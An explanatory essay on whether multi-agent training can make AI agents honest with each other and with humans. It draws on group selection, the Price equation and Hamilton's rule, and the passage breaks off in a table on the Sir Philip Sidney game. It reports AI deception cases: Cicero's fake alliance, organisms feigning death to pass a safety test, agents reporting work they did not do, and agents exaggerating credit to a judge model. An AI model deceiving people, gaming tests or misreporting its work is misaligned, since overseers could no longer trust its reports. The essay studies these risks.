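# Can multi-agent training select for honesty that extends to humans?

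## The question and the ideas it rests on

In multi-agent training, an AI agent's reward, or its survival into the next round, depends on what other learning agents do. Examples include two programs that learn Go by playing each other and a team of language models that share a task and a score. The agents often send each other signals or messages, which may inform or mislead. Biologists have long studied when animals signal truthfully to one another. Some AI safety researchers now hope that the pressures that made humans fairly honest with each other could work on AI agents too, while others expect the same training to produce liars. But people mostly want AI systems to be honest with humans, and it is far from obvious that honesty learned among agents would carry over.

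A comment thread from 2021 contains most of the disagreement. On 7 January 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted "Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety" on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Ngo thought it plausible that people became good at deception by competing with other humans, and that AI agents trained among other agents might do the same. One commenter pointed out that honesty arose that way too, and was therefore unsure whether a system trained alone to give answers that human raters like would be more or less deceptive than one trained among other agents.

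A second commenter disagreed, arguing that honesty evolved as a group dynamic because groups did better when their members could make credible commitments or when lying hurt the liar. A single AI that adapts to people is not under this pressure, because the people around it barely change while it learns, but agents that evolve together might be. The commenter therefore had some hope for honesty within a group of agents, under conditions that looked fragile, but none for honesty between agents and humans, where deception would almost certainly do better.

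The first commenter then suggested that multi-agent training might supply group selection pressure for honesty, or whatever other pressure had made humans honest. The reply cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's observation that evolution can favour self-sacrifice for close relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. The first commenter asked whether selection among AIs also needed to have that property, or whether the idea was that AIs might evolve to be honest with other AIs but not with humans. Nobody in the thread answered this question.

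The second commenter assumes that the human environment doesn't change. This is about right for a single training run, because the people who rate a model's answers do not grow warier when the model learns to flatter them. The assumption is less accurate over several years, since developers retrain models they catch lying and customers can leave. But that correction is slow and applies only to lies that somebody notices.

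### Why anyone would train agents together

Ngo's case for expecting multi-agent training starts from human history. People competed with rivals who kept improving, so the problems they faced stayed at roughly the right difficulty. Joel Leibo and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, and it was crucial to AlphaGo, which plays Go, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Cooperation was also useful enough to drive the development of language, which let people share ideas and build up skills and knowledge over generations. If general intelligence arose this way once, developers may well try to repeat the process.

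The danger comes from the same history, because competition between humans plausibly drove much of the development of deception, manipulation and hunger for power. These traits would be alarming in a very capable AI. An AI that learned only to answer questions might be safer and less inclined to pursue its own goals. Ngo also doubted that the usual approach to safety, writing a reward function that captures good behaviour, would work in an environment with many other agents. Agents there may learn a great deal that the reward function does not describe, much as humans were selected for reproductive success but came to speak languages. Fine-tuning them on real-world tasks afterwards might not override the motivations they had already acquired.

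Ngo did not believe that all eight claims were true as stated. One of them is that multi-agent training may also help safety by allowing new techniques, such as having agents learn the norms of a group. And if later fine-tuning cannot easily remove a habit of deceiving, which is the worry, it may not easily remove a habit of honesty either. Anyone who hopes to train honest agents in groups and then have them work for people is relying on their honesty to persist in this way.

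In 2021 most of this concerned systems that nobody had built, but researchers now train language models against one another. The *‘MARL’ directory*, a reading list on multi-agent reinforcement learning, includes two such papers from 2025. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues train models by self-play on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Sarkar and colleagues train them to play social deduction games, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. Neither kind of game gives opponents much reason to be honest with each other.

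Developers also run finished models in large groups, which adds to the reasons for training models in groups. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, a group of coordinating agents searched software for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation and coordination will dominate over uncoordinated search. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues from three prominent cases that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports more persistent deception from groups of language-model agents than from single agents.

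Softmax, a San Francisco start-up, has a research programme built on this hope. Its mission statement, *scaling alignment*, describes a plan to run multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds until small groups of agents learn to align with each other. The company uses "organic alignment" to mean that individuals who depend on one another adopt the flourishing of the group as a shared goal, as the cells of a body do. Groups that achieve this would become members of larger groups, and so on up to a scale at which agents can organically align with humans. The plan concerns shared goals in general, so honesty would have to follow from them. Humans come in at the last step, which the statement describes in the least detail.

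### How selection works

Selection, in the sense used here, is any process that makes some behaviours more common because of how they score. Biological evolution does it by copying. Suppose that a share $p$ of a population signals honestly and the rest deceive, and that agents leave copies in proportion to their scores. Write $f_H$ and $f_D$ for the average scores of the honest and the deceptive, and $\bar f$ for the average over everyone. From one generation to the next the honest share changes by

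$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(f_H - f_D)}{\bar f}.$$

If half the population is honest, and honest agents score 2 while deceivers score 3, the honest share falls to 40%.

Reinforcement learning selects among behaviors within a single agent. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes those that earned more reward more likely. Suppose an agent signals honestly with probability $p$, set by a single adjustable number $\theta$ through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The basic policy-gradient method adjusts $\theta$ after each try in proportion to the reward. The average adjustment is proportional to $p(1-p)(R_H - R_D)$, where $R_H$ and $R_D$ are the average rewards for honest and deceptive signals. This expression is nearly the same as the one for evolution, which is why arguments about animals can bear on machine learning.

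Population-based training combines the two. A developer trains many agents at once with reinforcement learning and periodically replaces the weaker ones with slightly altered copies of the stronger ones.

The formulas imply that honesty spreads only while it scores better, whatever the developer intended. They also imply that selection cannot favour a behaviour that never occurs, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is zero. Simple agents that start from random signals may have to produce honest signals by chance before selection can favour them. Language models have learned from human text, so they start with many honest and dishonest habits that selection can act on.

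In multi-agent training, the scores $f_H$ and $f_D$ also depend on how common honesty already is and on who is listening. Lying scores highest while most listeners are trusting, and its score falls as they learn to discount what they hear.

### Whose score counts

A developer who trains several agents together has to decide what each one learns from. Under individual reward, each agent learns from its own score, while under team reward, all members of a group receive one shared score. In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. The copies usually share one set of weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour), so anything one copy learns changes all of them.

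A made-up game shows how much depends on this. Two agents look for food in one of two boxes. The sender can see which box it is in, and the receiver has only the sender's signal to go by. If the sender tells the truth, they carry the food off together and get 4 points each. If the sender lies and the receiver believes it, the sender carries off only some of the food and gets 6 points, and the receiver gets nothing.

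| What the training compares | Truth | Lie | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's own reward | 4 | 6 | Lying |
| The team's total | 8 | 6 | Truth |
| Self-play: each copy's actions, by that copy's reward | 4 | 6 | Lying |
| Self-play: whole networks, by their average over both roles | 4 | 3 | Truth |

In the self-play rows, copies of one network fill both roles, and the network loses more as receiver than it gains as sender when it lies. Whether it learns honesty depends on how the algorithm assigns reward, because copies that share weights do not necessarily share interests. An evolutionary process that scores the whole network over both roles would favour honesty. The usual form of reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward of the copy that took it. Since the sending copy's lie earned 6, the algorithm makes the lie more likely, and it separately trains the receiving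 copy to ignore the signal, which ends up as noise.

Team reward removes the sender's incentive to deceive in this game, but it also makes it hard to tell which member deserves the credit, a problem Ngo described in an earlier essay, *AGIs as collectives*. His example, from work by Sunehag and colleagues in 2017, is an agent that gets in its teammates' way while learning a new skill. The shared reward drops, and the agent learns to stop trying. Honest signalling could be such a skill, since a truthful signal earns nothing until the others have learned to read it.

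Group selection is similar to team reward. It keeps or rewards whole groups by their joint score, while individual selection keeps or rewards agents by their own scores. Both team reward and group selection count only the scores of the group's members. If the agents in the example could raise their total by deceiving a third party, both methods would favour that lie for the same reason they favour truth between the agents.

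### Reliable signals and honest agents

Much of the evidence on how honesty evolves comes from agents so simple that it makes little sense to ask what they intend. For these agents, researchers instead measure signal reliability, which is how well a signal predicts the fact it is about. In the food game, each box holds the food half the time, so the signal "left" is worthless if the food is in the left box 50% of the times the sender uses it, and fairly reliable if the figure is 90%.

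Honesty in the fuller sense also requires that the sender's signals or statements match what it knows and that they not aim to create false beliefs. A sender that always points to the wrong box, hoping to keep the food for itself, is never honest, but its signal is perfectly reliable because a receiver who has caught on can find the food every time by going to the other box. A true statement can also be deceptive. For example, someone selling a car might truthfully say that a mechanic looked it over last week, but leave out that the mechanic found a cracked engine block so that the buyer will think the car is sound.

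Selection can make a signal unreliable without any intent to deceive. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) includes a case in which evolved digital organisms "played dead" in a safety test meant to eliminate fast replicators. *treacherous turns in the wild*, an Alignment Forum post, also describes such a case, in which the organisms replicated faster again after the test. The test removed organisms that replicated quickly during it, leaving those that were slow only there, so slow replication in the test no longer predicted slow replication outside it.

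The bargaining programs described in the same post are harder to classify. They learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Their developers called this deceit and stressed that no one had designed it and that the programs were only trying to reach their goals. Expressed interest became a poor guide to what the programs valued, but behaviour alone does not show whether they represented the other side's beliefs and set out to make them false. Language models provide more evidence, because researchers can compare what a model tells its partner with the information it had and, often, with the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

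### Two questions and four views

The commenter's unanswered question contains two questions. Does a given training setup make agents honest with each other, and does it make them honest with humans? A setup could do either without the other. For example, rival agents might bluff each other but stay honest with people if they are penalized heavily whenever they mislead a person. A developer's intention to build an honest agent does not guarantee one. Meta wanted Cicero, its program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, but *AI Deception* recounts that Cicero planned a fake alliance with a player to leave that player open to attack.

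In March 2026, the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still treated the conditions under which deceptive behaviour evolves as an open question. Each of the four main views on those conditions builds on a theory of how honest communication evolves, and the 2021 thread touched on all four.

One view is that honesty can spread through competition between groups. If training scores whole groups, honest groups beat groups of liars, so honesty can spread even though a liar does better than its own teammates. The Price equation gives the exact conditions for this. Haldane's remark about relatives reflects a second view, that relatedness is decisive. Relatedness here means how much more likely than chance a partner is to carry the same trait, and Hamilton's rule gives the point at which selection favors helping such a partner. The third view, which the second commenter's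 aside about expensive lies touches on, is that agents with conflicting interests will deceive whenever they benefit from it, so only a penalty on lying keeps them honest. The fourth view is that selection may well produce honesty, but a parochial honesty that agents show to members of their own group and not to outsiders, including humans.

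## The view that scoring whole groups favours honesty

Group selection can make honesty more common in a population even while honesty becomes rarer inside every group, because the more honest groups leave more copies. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about how often this happens in nature. That debate matters less for multi-agent training, because developers decide which agents train together and what to score.

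### A dispute about prudent animals

In 1962 the biologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals avoid exhausting their food supply by keeping their numbers below what it could support. An animal that holds back raises fewer young than it could, so he concluded that the restraint must have evolved for the good of the group, because groups that overused their food died out and prudent groups replaced them.

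Within a group, an animal that breeds as fast as it can eats the food its prudent neighbours leave and has more offspring than they do. In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, John Maynard Smith (1964) asked how far Wynne-Edwards was likely to be right, and sketched a model of mice that live in haystacks. In the retelling by Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8 Anatomy of a Model*, a single fertilised female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and settle new haystacks. Maynard Smith assumed that if a haystack contained even one gene for aggressiveness, aggressive mice would have replaced all the docile ones by the time the mice left, so docile mice could survive only in haystacks without that gene. The next Prosocial World essay, *Anatomy of a Model Continued*, objects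 that this assumption makes docility as disadvantageous within groups as possible.

Maynard Smith recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he and three colleagues had agreed one evening in Oxford that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but false. That same evening, they coined the term "kin selection" for an idea of William Hamilton's that they thought was right. George Williams made a more general form of the objection in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. As Prosocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* puts it, groups can evolve into adaptive units only if selection between groups is strong enough to counteract selection within them. This rule allows for group selection but puts the burden of proof on anyone who appeals to it.

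The same objection applies to signals. Researchers once explained animals' threat displays by their benefit to the group, since reliable warnings help animals avoid bloody fights. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, explains that if every animal retreats from threats because they are reliable, one that always threatens, whatever it plans to do, wins every contest and its descendants spread. In a population of AI agents that believe one another, the first agent to bluff could gain the same advantage.

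David Sloan Wilson revived group selection in 1975 by changing what counted as a group. Earlier models needed groups that stayed isolated for long periods and sometimes went extinct, which seemed rare in nature. *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976), a thesis built around the 1975 paper, describes how most organisms spend much of their lives in small temporary groups and then disperse. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, but the butterfly ranges over whole fields. Suppose some animals give a warning cry when a predator comes. Within each group the silent animals do better than the callers, but groups with many callers lose fewer members. If the animals scatter and form new groups before the silent ones take over, callers can become more common in the whole population.

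Wilson's model required only that groups differ in their mix of members, not that any go extinct. He and the philosopher Elliott Sober later developed it into a general theory in which selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Wilson's own thesis was more modest, and he conceded that the model could explain only traits that kin selection could also explain.

### How honesty can fall in every group and still rise

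George Price found a way to write evolutionary change as a sum of what happens between groups and what happens within them. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, who want universities to reward research groups as well as individual scientists, use this form:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Var}(z_g)\,\beta(w_g,z_g)+\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z_{ig})\,\beta(w_{ig},z_{ig})\big].$$

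Here $z$ is the trait, which is 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a liar. Its average, $\bar z$, is therefore the honest share of the population, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that share over one generation. Fitness, $w$, is the number of copies an agent leaves, and $\bar w$ is its average. The subscript $g$ marks a group's average, and $ig$ marks an individual within a group.

$\mathrm{Var}(z_g)$ is the variance in honesty between groups, which is zero if all groups have the same honest share. The slope $\beta(w_g,z_g)$ is how much a group's average fitness rises as its honest share goes from 0 to 1. Their product is the between-group part of the change. $\mathrm{Var}(z_{ig})$ is the variance in honesty within a group, and $\beta(w_{ig},z_{ig})$ is how much being honest changes a member's fitness relative to its groupmates. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over groups. This form of the equation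 assumes that copies resemble their parents exactly.

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one 80% honest and the other 20% honest. Each agent starts with a fitness of 1. Honest members make the group's messages more useful to everyone in it, including liars, so each member's fitness rises by 5 times the honest share of the group. Each honest agent also loses 1, the gain it gave up by not lying.

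| | Mostly honest group | Mostly lying group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Copies per honest agent | 4 | 1 | |
| Copies per liar | 5 | 2 | |
| Honest agents afterwards | 32 of 42 | 2 of 18 | 34 of 60 |
| Honest share | 80% to 76.2% | 20% to 11.1% | 50% to 56.7% |

In both groups, each liar leaves one more copy than each honest agent, so the share of honest agents falls. Their share of the combined population still rises because the mostly honest group grows to 42 agents, while the other grows to only 18.

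The equation separates the two effects. Average fitness is 4.2 in one group and 1.8 in the other, and their honest shares differ by 0.6, so the slope between groups is 4. Multiplying that slope by the variance between groups, 0.09, gives 0.36. Inside each group, the slope is −1 and the variance is 0.16, which gives −0.16. Dividing both products by the average fitness, 3, gives a gain of 0.120 between groups and a loss of 0.053 within them, which together make the rise of 6.7 percentage points.

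If both groups instead start at 50%, they have the same average fitness, so the between-group part is zero and the honest share falls to 41.7%. The game and the overall honest share at the start are the same as before, and only the arrangement of the agents has changed. In this game the honest share rises whenever more than a fifth of the total variance lies between groups. That figure is 36% when the groups start at 80% and 20%, and the honest share would fall if they started closer together than about 72% and 28%.

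The gain does not last if no agent ever moves between the groups. If both keep growing under the same rules, the honest share of the whole population climbs to about 64% in the third generation but falls below half in the sixth, because liars keep gaining inside the group that was mostly honest. Maynard Smith's mice had the same problem. Group selection works only if the groups are broken up in time and replaced by new ones that again differ from one another.

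### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders have tried group selection. Hens that share a cage may peck and even eat each other, and Tiokhin and colleagues note that the most productive hens in a coop also tend to be the most vicious. A breeder who breeds from the best layers may therefore end up with fewer eggs.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns started in 1982. Muir housed each sire's family together in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. By the sixth, hens in shared cages survived about as well as an unselected line kept in single cages, where hens had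 no cage-mates to attack them and 9.1% died.

The comparison hens lived alone, so they can't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) helps fill this gap by describing how Muir and a colleague bred hens from the same base population using either group or individual selection. Group selection greatly improved survival, whereas individual selection made it worse. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) cites a similar reversal in an experiment on flour beetles, in which selecting individuals for larger population size produced a smaller population in the next generation.

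Muir's hens were caged in families, so relatedness may explain some of the result. In a separate experiment, Muir and colleagues selected quail for body weight, keeping 16 birds to a cage. Some cages held half-siblings, and in others no two birds had the same father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. The method for choosing breeders counted the group's performance only when relatives lived together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of living with relatives from the effect of selecting on group performance.

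The hens also stopped injuring each other, but that is different from becoming honest. The same selection should work against lying to groupmates, since lying and pecking both benefit one member at another's expense. But unlike a peck, a lie works only on a receiver that has learned to trust the signal. Researchers have since tested signalling directly in colonies of evolved robots.

### Deciding what a group is

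In selection, a group is a set of agents that the training process keeps or discards based on a shared score. It could be the five agents in a single episode, a fixed team that works together for months, or many copies of one model. Agents that work on the same task are not a group in this sense if the developer ranks them against each other afterwards.

Selecting models by ranking them against their teammates can be worse than not selecting at all. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which the players at a table had to contribute enough between them to reach a target or risk losing. When the population was a single table, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it always finished ahead of its tablemates. With the risk set at 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of a model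 picked at random. When the risk was moderate or high, selection switched to a more generous model once the population reached seven or eight agents. This wider comparison still used individual payoffs, and at low risk it kept favouring the least generous model.

A developer who wants honest groups should therefore compare teams rather than rank members within a team. This takes more computing, because ten teams of ten give only ten scores to choose between, while scoring individuals would give a hundred. Breeders face a similar problem. Keeping whole families leaves few families to breed from, which leads to inbreeding and limits later improvement. Muir and colleagues calculated that putting only 20% of the weight on the group would come close to the best possible result in their quail while reducing this problem.

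### Deciding how to remix the groups

Training runs often draw a new random set of agents for each episode. This sensibly exposes agents to varied partners, but it removes most of the variation between groups. Wilson's thesis includes an exact result for this case: if groups form at random, selection favours a trait only when it raises the fitness of the agent that has it, however much it helps others. In the example above, an honest agent in a group of ten gives up 1 and gets back $5/10$ as its share of the benefit. This is a net loss of 0.5, so honesty declines. The proportion of honest agents would fall from 50% to about 46% in one generation.

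In random groups of four, the same agent would get back $5/4$, a net gain. Honesty would spread, even though liars would still do better than honest agents in the same group. Small groups help because the share of honest agents varies more between them by chance, just as getting at least three-quarters heads is common in four coin tosses but very rare in a hundred.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a similar problem with large groups. They asked three language models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for games about shared resources. They then simulated 512 users who met in random groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the choices of users who scored better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did poorly. The strategies exchanged no messages, so the result concerns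 contributions to a common good, but honesty that benefits the whole group and disadvantages the speaker has the same structure.

To favour honesty that lowers an agent's own fitness in bigger groups, a developer has to make the groups differ more than they would by chance. One way is to fill each new group with copies of a single agent. In the example, groups would be wholly honest, with a fitness of 5, or wholly dishonest, with a fitness of 1, and one round of selection would raise honesty from 50% to 83%. A less drastic way is to form new groups by splitting successful ones, without mixing all the agents together. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) compares models of this kind. Splitting groups more randomly made the resulting groups more varied and increased cooperation, while stronger selection within groups reduced cooperation.

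A third option is to keep the agents mixed and apply group scoring to only one part of each. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested this with reinforcement learning in two simple video games. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples, but apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean up waste, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which gave it extra reward depending on how well the agents were doing. The policy network learned during play, while the reward network evolved more slowly.

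Wang and colleagues first gave every agent its own reward network, placed agents in random groups and evolved each agent by its own score. The extra reward from the networks gave no benefit in the game Cleanup, where the group's total stayed near zero, and only a moderate one in Harvest. The researchers then gave all five agents in an episode the same reward network and selected reward networks by the group's total. The groups did well in both games, even when partners were random and policies were still selected by individual score. Putting cooperative agents together also worked, but only if they had reward networks.

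This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use group selection in machine learning, since it needs neither clones nor stable teams. However, the agents knew one another's rewards exactly, so they had no need to ask how the others were doing and no chance to lie about it. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noisy signals and deception in later work.

### Deciding who gets the score

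Ellen and colleagues use a single formula to cover the continuous range from individual to group selection. Each animal's selection score is its own result plus $g$ times the sum of its groupmates' results, so $g=0$ gives individual selection and $g=1$ gives group selection. The same formula works as a reward for a learning agent. In the earlier food game, the sender's reward is then $4+4g$ for telling the truth and 6 for a successful lie, so truth earns more once $g$ exceeds one half. In the groups of ten, honesty lowers the honest agent's own result by 0.5 on balance but raises each of the nine others' results by 0.5, so any $g$ above one ninth is enough to favour honesty.

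Suppose the developer uses a pure team reward ($g=1$), so that every member of a group of ten receives the group's average, which is 1 plus 4 times its honest share. Liars and honest agents in the same group then get the same reward, so the slope within the group is zero and the within-group part of the Price equation disappears. With groups at 80% and 20% honest, the overall honest share rises to 62% instead of 56.7%. Tiokhin and colleagues call this shared fate, meaning that members can improve their own prospects only by improving the group's. Deceiving outsiders can still improve the group's prospects.

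If both groups start at 50% honest, though, a pure team reward leaves the level of honesty unchanged. Copying agents by a shared score can spread honesty only if some groups are already more honest than others. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that difference between groups, because it selects among a single agent's actions. When one agent in a group of ten switches to honesty, the group's average rises by 0.4, and the agent can learn from that increase even if all groups are equally honest.

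### Free-riders and the problem of credit

The credit problem that Ngo described gets worse as teams grow. In a team of ten whose other members are each honest half the time, an agent that switches to honesty raises the reward by 0.4, but the others' choices typically move it by about 0.6 in either direction. With a hundred agents, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2, so an agent needs many more episodes to learn the effect of its own honesty. In the meantime, the training algorithm can reinforce lies, because a liar on a high-scoring team gets the same reward as its honest teammates.

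Agents that do nothing benefit in the same way. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem in multi-agent training, including that of language models. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), notes that an early method for training language models as a team gave them a shared reward and did not directly address free-riding. Laziness may be as serious a problem for honesty as lying. An agent that reports "no problems found" without looking misleads its team, and is not penalised if another agent catches the problems.

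The usual remedy is to estimate what each member contributed. Ice hockey teams do this with the plus-minus statistic, which, as Tiokhin and colleagues explain, reflects how a team performs with a player on the ice and without. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists several versions for machine learning. One of them, the difference reward, can take this form:

$$D_i = G(\text{team}) - G(\text{team without agent } i),$$

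where $G$ is the team's score. The subtracted part does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so whatever raises $D_i$ also raises the score of the team. The agent gets a clearer signal and still has no reason to mislead its teammates for its own gain. Another method uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over many possible line-ups of the team.

Such methods can help language models, at least on a small scale. *COSAC* (2026) reports a test in which four small models answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the reasoning and answers of those before it. When the team earned its reward for agreeing on the correct answer, estimating each agent's credit gave a final reward of 0.910, against 0.838 for a comparison method. The error bars on those figures overlap slightly, but the advantage was clearer over the whole course of training. When the reward depended on individual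 correctness instead, the comparison method finished slightly ahead.

Estimating credit carries its own risk for honesty. The difference reward is safe because it comes from the team's actual results with and without the agent, but calculating it exactly means rerunning the task without each member, which takes a lot of compute for teams of large models. Having another model read the conversation and judge who contributed most could take less compute, but an agent could then increase its reward by exaggerating its part or hiding a teammate's, so training would again reward misleading the group. Agents that talk to each other constantly would have many opportunities to do this. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that people game any measure used to reward them, especially when it is only loosely connected to the result that matters.

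## The view that honesty follows relatedness

A biologist could also analyse the two groups of ten one agent at a time, without treating the groups as things that selection acts on. What matters then is who gains from an agent's honesty and how likely those agents are to be honest themselves. William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Selection favours a behaviour that costs the actor $c$ and gives another agent $b$ when

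$$rb>c,$$

where $r$ is relatedness. Hamilton's own values, which Wild and West (2026) quote in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, are 1 for clones, a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins. Helping a cousin therefore has to bring the cousin more than eight times what it costs the helper.

In the food game, a sender that tells the truth gets 4 points instead of 6, and the receiver gets 4 instead of none. Selection favours truth when $4r>2$, which means relatedness $r$ must be above one half. This holds between clones and fails between cousins, while full siblings are exactly at the threshold. A reward that counted the partner's points at weight $g$ had the same threshold, because $g$ has the same effect in a reward function as $r$ has in evolution.

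### Two ways of doing the same sum

In the example with two groups, one 80% honest and the other 20%, eight of the ten honest agents are in the first group. So an honest agent's group is 68% honest on average, while a liar's is 32% honest. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. It also equals the share of the total variance in honesty that lies between the groups, $0.09/0.25$.

An honest agent pays 1 and gives half a point to each of the ten members of its group, itself included, which makes 5 in all. Since $0.36\times5=1.8$ exceeds 1, honesty spreads, as it did under the Price equation. The two methods have to agree here. Write $V_B$ for the variance between groups, $V_W$ for the variance within them and $V_T$ for the total. Price's sum for this game is

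$$V_B(b-c)-V_Wc=V_Bb-V_Tc=V_T(rb-c),\qquad r=V_B/V_T.$$

Putting in the numbers gives $0.25\times0.8=0.2$, and dividing by the average fitness of 3 gives the same rise of 6.7 percentage points.

The results for other arrangements follow too. In randomly formed groups, an agent reliably resembles only itself, so $r$ is one tenth in groups of ten and a quarter in groups of four. $rb$ is therefore 0.5 in groups of ten, below the threshold of 1, and 1.25 in groups of four, above it. In groups filled with copies of one agent, $r$ is 1. So for this game, people who recommend selecting whole groups and people who recommend raising relatedness make the same prediction.

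### What biologists still dispute

The entomologist E. O. Wilson had been one of the main supporters of Hamilton's theory for explaining sterile worker insects, but he turned against it in *The evolution of eusociality*, a paper written with two mathematical biologists. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) objected to inclusive fitness, the sum of an action's effects on the actor and on others, with the effects on others weighted by relatedness. They argued that the method works only under narrow assumptions, including weak selection and effects that simply add up between pairs. When those assumptions hold, it gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation of who leaves more offspring, so they saw no reason to use it. Many models do produce a condition that some quantity must exceed $c/b$, but they found that this quantity is typically not relatedness.

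Ant and bee colonies are families, and supporters of kin selection had taken this as evidence that relatedness made workers give up breeding. Nowak and colleagues also disputed this. They thought the cause was the advantage of a defensible nest, and that colonies are families because they grow by keeping their offspring at home.

The reaction was fierce, and one of the critical replies had 137 signatories, by the count in Woodford (2019), *Evaluating inclusive fitness*. In 2015 Liao, Rong and Queller re-examined the 2010 model in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused their critics of dubious mathematics and of misrepresenting the results. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, left the question of exact equivalence to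 theoreticians and argued that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insight. By their account, the other side now accepted that relatedness matters and claimed only that other factors decide the outcome when relatedness is high and constant, a point Queller and his colleagues considered obvious from Hamilton's rule.

The objection about adding up is partly right for signals. In the two-group example, each honest agent gives its groupmates half a point whatever the others do, but real messages are worth little until receivers have learned to trust them. So $b$ may be close to zero in a population of liars and large in an honest one, and the same $r$ could sustain lying in the first population and honesty in the second. Wild and West use a statistical form of the rule that allows for this. In it, $b$ is the slope of an agent's fitness on its partner's behaviour, $c$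 is minus the slope on its own behaviour, and both may change as the population does. This form holds much more widely, but a developer can't work out $b$ without already knowing how honest the population is.

Ellis (2018), in *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory*, lists kin selection against multilevel selection among the field's major unresolved controversies, citing the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha. Part of the dispute is whether Hamilton's accounting and the Price equation describe the same causes when they give the same total. If honesty earned the honest agent 1 extra point and had no effect on anyone else, the group with more honest agents would still grow faster. The Price equation would attribute 36% of the change to selection between groups, although being in a group made no difference to any agent. Hamilton's accounting seems more faithful to the causes in that case,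 but the Price equation seems closer to what happens when a developer deletes whole teams and copies others.

Neither calculation can show whether grouping or scoring made some agents honest, because both start from a table of traits and offspring. Wild and West state that their regression assumes a causal relationship and does not infer one. To find out, a developer would have to change either the grouping or the scoring and train again.

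The latest argument is over a proposal by Fromhage and colleagues to add the help an individual receives to its inclusive fitness, which Wild and West replied would be double counting. An honest agent in a good group both benefits others and benefits from their honesty. Crediting it with both would count the benefit it receives twice, because that benefit is already credited to the agent that gave it, and would make honesty look more successful than it is.

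### Sir Philip Sidney's water bottle

Hamilton's rule is simplest for help that the giver controls. A signal has an effect only if somebody acts on it, so the receiver's interests matter as well as the sender's. In 1991 Maynard Smith devised a small game to study this, the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, lying wounded on a battlefield, gave his water to another wounded soldier. Natural selection would not favor doing this for a stranger, so Maynard Smith made the soldier Sidney's brother, as he explains in Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*.

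The donor has the water. If it keeps the water it survives for certain, and if it gives the water away it survives with probability $U$. The beneficiary survives for certain if it gets the water. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability $V$. Only the beneficiary knows whether it is thirsty, but it can send a signal, which lowers its own payoff by $c$. Each player's inclusive fitness is its own payoff plus $r$ times the other's:

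$$F_i=P_i+rP_j.$$

If $U=0.8$ and $V=0.85$, the donor loses 0.2 by giving water and saves a thirsty relative's life, so it wants to give to a thirsty beneficiary when $r>0.2$. A beneficiary that isn't thirsty gains 0.15 from the water, which is less than the donor loses, so the donor never wants to give to it. But that beneficiary still wants the water if $0.15>0.2r$, which gives it a reason to lie.

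| Relatedness | Donor's gain from giving to a thirsty partner | Gain from a successful lie when not thirsty | Signal cost needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.13 | None works, because the donor never gives |
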